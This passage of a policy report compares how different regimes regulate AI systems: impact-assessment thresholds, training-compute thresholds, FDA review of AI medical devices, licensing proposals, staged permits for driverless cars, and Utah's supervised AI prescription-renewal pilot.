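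The UK Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Spending nine seconds reviewing each case, as the bank's employees did, might not be enough to count. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, but White & Case reported after the July amendments that talks on the proposal were still going on.

### Canada's questionnaire

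Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use automated systems in administrative decisions. The assessment has about a hundred questions about matters such as the data, the people affected and whether the effects are reversible. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
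|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

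From Level II upwards, the department must also have experts review the system. At Levels III and IV, the department also needs permission from a named person or body that can refuse.

A graded scale avoids treating a slightly risky system like a very dangerous one. Firms that spoke to the DRCF about agents similarly wanted duties to depend on how much autonomy a system has and where it is used, rather than on whether it is labelled "agentic".

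The weakness is that the department that wants the system also answers the assessment's questions. The assessment also deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions. This would move a system that scored 58% from Level III to Level II, so it could make final decisions without a person's involvement and would no longer need approval from the head of the department. The deduction is reasonable if the precautions make the system safer, but some of the points are for consultation and paperwork, which may not make it safer.

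Adding up the answers can also hide a serious risk. A simple program that can end someone's disability benefit may get few points for complexity or sensitive data, which partly offsets its points for harm. A rule that puts any system with irreversible effects in at least Level III would fix this, but it would also give departments a reason to call effects reversible.

### Training compute in the EU and California

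For the most capable general-purpose models, both the EU and California base their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

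The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

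California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework for them. Under these rules, neither California nor the EU requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

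Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure covers later stages of training as well as the first.

California's SB 53 has a gap, because a Claude model trained below the law's compute threshold can be among the most capable in the world and still need no report. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since it may have other models above the threshold, but the law's main duties apply only to those models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts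 AI models, outside the rules.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but at five times the EU's. Some Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's statement does not establish whether any used less than 10^25, so it is not evidence of a similar gap in the EU.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. However, the lower threshold may soon miss models as capable as those it covers now. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, in three. SB 53 provides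 for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

Compute is also hard to check. Laboratories usually keep their figures secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator relying on outside estimates could have thought these models were above California's threshold.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the data but points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make the model much more capable.

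### A ranking tool that decides who is interviewed

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. Software scores each applicant's written answers and lists the applications in a "suggested order". The recruiter can open any application but reads only the top 20 and invites eight people to interview.

The European Commission gives almost this example and classes the software as high-risk, even though the recruiter makes the final choice. The case is harder if the product starts as a searchable database of CVs, which the draft treats as exempt. If an update then sorts the search results by predicted suitability, the product has begun to evaluate people and should lose its exemption. The provider might see the update as a minor improvement and never reconsider the product's classification.

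Under the GDPR, the outcome depends on how the recruiter works. No human considered the 480 applicants below the cut-off, so there is a strong argument that the software alone rejected them. The SCHUFA reasoning could also apply to the company that supplies the scores. A rejected applicant would need records of which applications the recruiter opened to prove any of this, and those records belong to the employer.

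If a questionnaire asked only whether the hiring software assists or replaces a human decision-maker, the employer could honestly answer "assists" even if the software in effect makes the decision. A better question would be how many of the last 100 people interviewed had ranked below the cut-off. If none had, the ranking decides who gets an interview. A compute threshold would almost certainly not cover the software, which could run on a small model.

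Field of use works best as the threshold for software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is an obvious field to list, and the provider knows before release that its product ranks applicants, so nobody has to wait for evidence about how a particular recruiter behaves.

### Small actions that add up

A retailer's agent might handle three million refund requests a year and wrongly refuse one in ten. If the average refund were £4, customers would lose £1.2 million a year. Refunds are not on the AI Act's list, and a loss of £4 is hardly a significant effect under Article 22. A questionnaire about the effect on each customer would give a low score, and a limit on the value of single transactions would never apply. The AI Act's rule on linked actions would not cover the refusals either, because the actions must together serve a listed purpose.

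The same problem arises with political content. AI systems intended to influence elections are high-risk, but the Commission's draft leaves out general recommender systems that also recommend political content. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) points out that the draft nonetheless accepts that these systems can influence political opinions. A slight bias could matter a great deal across a billion recommendations, even if one recommended video matters little.

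The EU also uses a threshold based on how many people a system reaches, rather than how much computing went into it. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can receive a special designation. It must then assess its risks to society, including to elections, and undergo yearly audits. The EU's July 2026 amendments make these assessments and audits the starting point for supervising AI built into such platforms.

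A similar count could work for the refund agent, with the retailer needing a review after, for example, 50,000 refusals. The retailer could avoid this by dividing the work among several agents or subsidiaries, so the rule would have to add up refusals across all of them. Even then, 100 small shops could use the same faulty agent without any of them reaching the limit. To catch this, the count would have to cover the supplier's system across all its customers, and the supplier would have to collect the figures.

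Counting customers would also help with the ranking tool. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if 200 employers use the same software, it can make the same mistake about them at every one.

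## Approval of a system before it is released

A threshold determines which systems must be checked before release, but the checks vary in strictness. In the weakest form of approval, the provider declares that its own system meets the rules. In a stronger form, an accredited outside body must agree, and in the strongest, a regulator examines the evidence and decides whether the system can be released.

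### Who checks high-risk systems in the EU

Under the European Commission's text of Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies. This includes software that helps detectives judge the reliability of evidence.

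The eighth area is biometrics. Here a provider needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation, to examine its system unless it has fully applied the recognised technical standards, so it also needs one if no standards exist. According to the European Union's July 2026 amending law, both the standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment were running late. A provider could therefore have no standard to follow and no notified body ready to examine its system.

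AI inside a product, such as a lift or a medical device, goes through the procedure that already applies to the product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows the recognised standards in full. The July amendments confirm that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, if it also follows the standards for AI.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, which it continues to monitor afterwards. It can ask for further tests or refuse a certificate. However, the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that often refuses certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one.

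The July amendments reduce this problem for some systems. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment of the high-risk systems it supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment if the body does the work badly. The provider still pays, but it should no longer be able to choose its assessor.

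### Three routes through the FDA

In the United States, a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a medical device can be released. A company that needs its permission normally takes one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on the market | That the new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | 1,553 | 134 days |
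| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 40 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 | 349 days |

The counts come from *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), an analysis of the FDA's public list of AI devices. The FDA added 18 entries in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) and cover devices listed by November 2024. The premarket approval figure is based on only four devices, and individual 510(k) reviews took from 7 to 722 days.

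The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one only under premarket approval, so it has approved about 1% of the AI entries on its list. The FDA also examines devices that take the other routes, but 510(k) does not require a company to test its device on new patients. The company can instead compare its device with an older one, whose maker may have compared that device with one older still. Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices back through such chains to devices with no AI.

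The evidence behind these decisions is often thin. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that only 33 of 717 radiology devices had undergone prospective testing, on new cases instead of old records. Research on whether patients end up healthier is rarer still, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports. A regulator's approval can therefore be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because much of its value depends on what the applicant has to prove.

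### Two ways to get a decision wrong

A stricter approval test lets fewer harmful systems through but usually blocks more beneficial ones.

Suppose companies apply to release 100 diagnostic tools. Ninety would each save 10 lives a year, and ten would each cause 40 deaths a year. A lenient test stops seven of the harmful tools and five of the useful ones, so the approved tools save 850 lives a year and cause 120 deaths, a net gain of 730 lives. A strict test stops nine harmful tools but also 30 useful ones, so the approved tools save 600 lives and cause 40 deaths, a net gain of 560.

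The lenient test saves 170 more lives a year, but a regulator might still prefer the strict one, because a regulator judged by the deaths it can be blamed for would choose 40 over 120. The families of the 120 people can name the device and the agency that approved it. When someone dies because a useful tool was not on the market, they and their family will probably never hear of the tool. The company whose product the regulator refused does know, but its complaints are easy to discount because it wants to sell the product.

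It is unclear how far this explains the FDA's behaviour towards AI. An agency that feared only wrongful approval would be unlikely to accept 96% of AI authorisations going through its least demanding route, although that share may also reflect how Congress designed the routes and pressure from companies for speed. The available data are also one-sided, because researchers can follow what happens to devices on the FDA's list, but the list leaves out devices that the agency refused or that companies never submitted.

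### What FDA review has missed

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. These devices had 182 recall events between them, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

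Of the 182 recall events for AI devices, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Still, 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. The 43% is a share of recall events, so a device with many recalls counts many times.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. They counted both tests on old patient records and trials on new patients as validation. Among the recalled devices, those with no validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on old records and 2.0 for those tested on new patients.

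*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank when the model accounted for other device features. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Hardware mattered more, with a recall rate of 12.1% for software combined with a device and 2.1% for software alone.

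Recalls are also an imperfect measure of wrongful approval. A company may recall a device over a fault that no reasonable test would have found, and a harmful device may stay on sale because nobody reports it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell more units and monitor them more closely.

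Ren and colleagues found that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of trouble with how people used them, including uses the manufacturer had not expected. Better evidence before release might not prevent this kind of problem, because a clinical trial with trained staff could easily miss it.

### The case for licensing AI

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose a stricter rule than the AI Act's. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had proved to a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Inconclusive evidence would then count against the provider instead of the person claiming harm. A job applicant who sues over a hiring tool normally gets nothing if they cannot prove discrimination, but under a licence the provider could not sell the tool without first proving it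 was fair.

The argument for approving a system before it is released has four premises: regulators can foresee the harms, remedies after release come too late, usable tests exist, and the assessor is competent and independent.

Many harms are foreseeable once a provider has specified a system's use. Malgieri and Pasquale mention melanoma-detection software whose training data may not represent patients of all racial backgrounds. An assessor can ask about this before anyone misses a cancer. But in *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), four academics compare AI to electricity and doubt that legislators can anticipate how people will use a general-purpose technology.

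Malgieri and Pasquale propose licensing AI systems for specific purposes. They describe research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a computer mouse. A health service could get a licence to use the finding for early diagnosis, but a company could not get one to discriminate against people with the disease. This approach works well for a system with one or a few uses, but is much less useful for a chatbot, because the developer could not list all its uses.

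Malgieri and Pasquale argue that lawsuits take years and that large companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They also cite Italy's data protection authority, which blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023. Some users had become attached to it and suffered distress. By then, the regulator could harm people by either allowing the chatbot or banning it. An earlier decision might have avoided this dilemma.

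The Verfassungsblog article replies that liability gives firms a continuing reason to update and improve their information, because they have to pay for errors. A program that reads number plates at a car park needs little new data after release, but a chatbot needs it constantly, so a licence based on last year's data may show only that the chatbot was safe last year.

Malgieri and Pasquale accept much of this. They want licence renewals, continuing audits and later enforcement as well as prior approval, so the dispute is over whether liability is enough without a licence. Liability is probably enough for a wrong parking charge, since the operator can refund the money, but not for a missed cancer.

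The weakest premise in the case for prior approval is that usable tests exist. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard "may not seem administrable now", and would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. The Verfassungsblog article criticises a draft of the AI Act that required training data to be free of errors and complete. To find the errors in a dataset, an assessor must already know the truth, at least roughly. Nobody knows whether applicants a bank turned down would have repaid their loans, so nobody can fully check a credit model's predictions about them. The final Act requires such data only to the best extent possible, which is more realistic but gives an assessor less to enforce.

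AI developers often have vastly more resources than the authorities, which makes it difficult to find a competent assessor. Malgieri and Pasquale give the same disparity as a reason to distrust later enforcement. Licence fees could pay for more staff, but unless they go into the general budget, they could also make an authority dependent on a few large applicants, much as a notified body depends on its customers.

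Critics also expect approval to favour established companies. The Verfassungsblog article argues that heavy duties on developers help large firms, which can more easily bear the legal risk. Malgieri and Pasquale would limit this advantage with size thresholds, such as one for systems that affect more than a million people.

The FDA's record offers some reassurance. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 228 of the 372 companies with listed AI devices had only one product. The slower De Novo route can even help later applicants, because 22 of the 40 grants created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through the quicker 510(k) route. But the list includes only companies whose devices were authorised, nearly all of them by showing that their device resembled an existing one. A start-up that had something new but could not afford to wait a year may never have applied.

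### Approval of frontier models

Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider an approval regime for them, but only after taking several preparatory steps. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine the comparison with the FDA and warn that simply copying drug approval would suit AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain.

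A model changes when its developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools, whereas a drug is a fixed compound that a company tests on people with a particular illness. Regulators also cannot run a trial of the harms that worry them most, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Evaluators instead test whether a model can carry out parts of such an attack in a simulation, and then have to judge how likely someone is to use it that way.

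Approval before release could reasonably cover a short list of severe dangers and leave everything else to other rules. This weakens the objection about unforeseeable uses, because an evaluator can test whether a model can break into computer networks without knowing what else people will use it for. Approval would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

The FDA's experience also suggests avoiding a shortcut like 510(k), which developers in a hurry would want, in which they show that a new model is equivalent to the last one. Companies build frontier models to do what earlier models could not, so equivalence would be least convincing for the models that most need examination.

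Neither the EU nor any US state with a frontier AI law requires a frontier model to be approved before release. In the EU, a face-recognition system that a developer builds on its own model may need outside assessment under the AI Office, but the model itself does not. California, New York and Illinois have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

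China comes closer to prior approval. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public-facing services that can influence opinion. In practice, companies have needed the regulator's clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. The checks focus on prohibited content, including political content, so a model that can help with a cyberattack could still pass them.

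The US federal government has no statute for licensing AI models, but in 2026 it began to act as if it had one. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

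The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes and sharply criticises these events. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but "de facto licensing" is a fair label because OpenAI held back a product until the government answered. The 12-day wait was short by the FDA's standards, but a company that applies to the FDA knows which route it is on and what it has to show. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the administration treats two companies alike.

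Several proposals in Congress would require approval for AI models or let the government block them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. The table lists four other proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the first three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Wilkins (2026) describes the last in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

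| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and whether to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model; no binding safety standards |
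| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Whether a company may work on advanced AI at all |

Only the MONITOR Act makes approval of each release the normal procedure. The SAFE AI Act goes further in another respect, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. A check at public release would come too late to prevent any harm the model caused while only its developer's staff had access to it.

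All of these proposals need tests and people to run them. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that federal plans relied on did not yet exist. It also warned of the risk that Congress would override state laws quickly and take years to build the replacement. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, but the federal rules would still be slow to arrive. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

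## Deployment conditions and staged permission

A regulator that is unsure about an AI system can allow it within limits, known as deployment conditions, and relax them as evidence comes in. For example, it can let the system handle a few hundred real cases under supervision and count the mistakes. If the regulator could only approve or refuse the system outright, it would have to predict how the system would behave, usually from tests the developer ran.

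Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. This pilot includes all the main kinds of condition. The examples in the table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, and from the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

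| Kind of condition | Example from the Utah pilot |
|---|---|
| Place | Utah residents only |
| User group | Patients who already have a prescription for one of about 190 drugs |
| Volume | 250 prescriptions in a drug group before doctors stop approving each one in advance |
| Supervision | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase |
| Insurance | Malpractice cover that includes AI errors, or proof that the company can pay by itself |
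| Reporting | Monthly reports to the state |
| Expiry | 12 months, unless the state agrees to an extension |

Limits on location, users and volume cap the harm a bad system can do. Supervision stops individual mistakes, and insurance helps pay for those it misses. Reports give the regulator evidence, and an expiry date on the permission gives the regulator a reason to review them.

### What 250 cases can prove

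Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^250. That chance is 5% when p is about 1.2%, so a clean run rules out, with 95% confidence, error rates above 1.2%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.)

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. A regulator might accept that if the typical error were a missed chance to switch someone to a better allergy tablet. But Doctronic's list also includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a wrong renewal of one of these could lead to a fatal bleed. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

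A short trial is much better at exposing bad systems than at identifying excellent ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A trial of 250 cases without a failure raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 91%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same result raises it only to 56%.

These figures hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2.4%. The trial cases must also resemble the later ones, and they may not if the first volunteers are unusually healthy or unusually good at describing their symptoms.

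### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles grants driverless-car companies permission in stages. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. New rules of 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

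Heavy trucks previously could not get a permit. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that people who drive the vehicles remotely now need a permit, while remote assistants, who only advise a vehicle, need an ordinary driving licence. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Robotaxi companies must still satisfy a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* notes that the rules also allow emergency geofencing, which lets officials put an area off limits to driverless cars at short notice.

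The mileage requirement can expose a car that drives badly, but it cannot show that a car is less deadly than a human driver. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving. By the same arithmetic as before, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars did no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about five years to cover that distance. Only large-scale deployment can provide useful evidence about deaths, so the DMV has to keep supervising after it grants the last permit. It must also be willing to withdraw permission, as it did when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

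Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers. The Act uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for safety. A company must accept responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driver's seat for it. The government planned to issue permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

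Under international type approval, a national authority tests a model of vehicle once, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the result, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat the tests in each country. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers cars that stay in lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. Type approval works best for tasks like motorway driving that are much the same everywhere.

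The United States does not require prior federal approval for ordinary vehicles. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and the regulator can order a recall later. A company needs federal permission only if its vehicle departs from those standards, such as by having no steering wheel. The usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. California's permits therefore fill a gap, because a car can meet every federal equipment standard and still drive unsafely, for example by running a red light.

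### Prescription renewals in Utah

A patient who uses Doctronic's system proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks a prescription database. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Under its escalation rules, it sends complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

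Under the original agreement, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now moves to the second step separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the state's approval.

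This improves on the old rule, under which 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one patient per drug. Under the new rule, if there were nine groups, doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The rule still treats the drugs in a group as if they carried similar risks, so the choice of drugs in each group matters. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

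The final phase would often miss rare errors. If the system made ten serious errors in a month with 10,000 renewals, a random 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of them.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state published for the first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. Of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They considered about 87 of the referrals overcautious.

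A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. Neither doctor accepted the renewal in about 22 of every 1,000 requests. That is short of a perfect record, although a doctor who wants a blood test has not necessarily found a dangerous mistake.

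The state's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. But these doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about a new symptom, both it and the doctor could miss it. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has started an independent evaluation. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal some of what the software's questions miss.

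After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. A trial with ordinary patients would probably miss these, because few patients try to deceive the software.

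The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors. In April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. The department refused to suspend the pilot but kept the power to change or cancel it.

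That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board's worry about missed assessments applies mostly to the later phases, when a doctor sees the case only afterwards or not at all. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

It is also not entirely clear who is responsible for errors. Every prescription carries a doctor's name, but the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software authorised. Injured patients keep their right to sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on the state's advisory group, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

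ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The pilot's first term was due to end in October, and the state said it would have to make a new decision for the pilot to continue.

Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose system issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after issue for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That may be acceptable here because the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not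 treat severe acne, but 100 patients would be far too few for heart drugs.

### Updates that make the evidence out of date

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many referrals overcautious. A retuned system would approve some of those 87 cases in every 1,000, but it might also approve cases that the old version rightly referred. The doctors' earlier reviews would be poor evidence about these new approvals. Under the agreement, information about patients' outcomes is also expected to be used to train the software, so the system may change during the trial.

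The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices called the predetermined change control plan, which Congress put into law in 2022. In its application, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

For example, a company that sells stroke-detection software might get permission to support a third brand of scanner once the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in 1,000 new scans. If the version finds only 90%, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to start detecting tumours, because updates must stay within the device's intended use.

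The company normally runs these tests itself, so the FDA depends on its honesty and on later inspections. The tests should compare each update with the version the FDA originally reviewed. If the plan instead allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates.

Change control plans suit products whose makers control the updates. A hospital's AI agent might run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may replace the model every few months. The hospital cannot describe those changes in advance, but it can refuse to switch until the new version has passed the same tests as the old one. Utah could similarly send a drug group back to the first phase after any update that changes which renewals the software approves.

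### Sandboxes and permanent pilots

Utah's pilots operate in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator waives or adapts particular rules so a company can test a product under supervision. This lets lawmakers see how a product works before they rewrite a rule for everyone. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they must still compensate anyone they injure.

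A state sandbox can waive only state rules, so Utah's agreement would not remove any need for Nolla's or Doctronic's system to get the FDA's permission. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device, in which case it might need that permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, and the federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years. A waiver that long is hard to see as an experiment, because a regulator would probably learn most of what it could from a pilot in the first two or three years. After that, the waiver would mainly be a different set of rules for the companies that had one.

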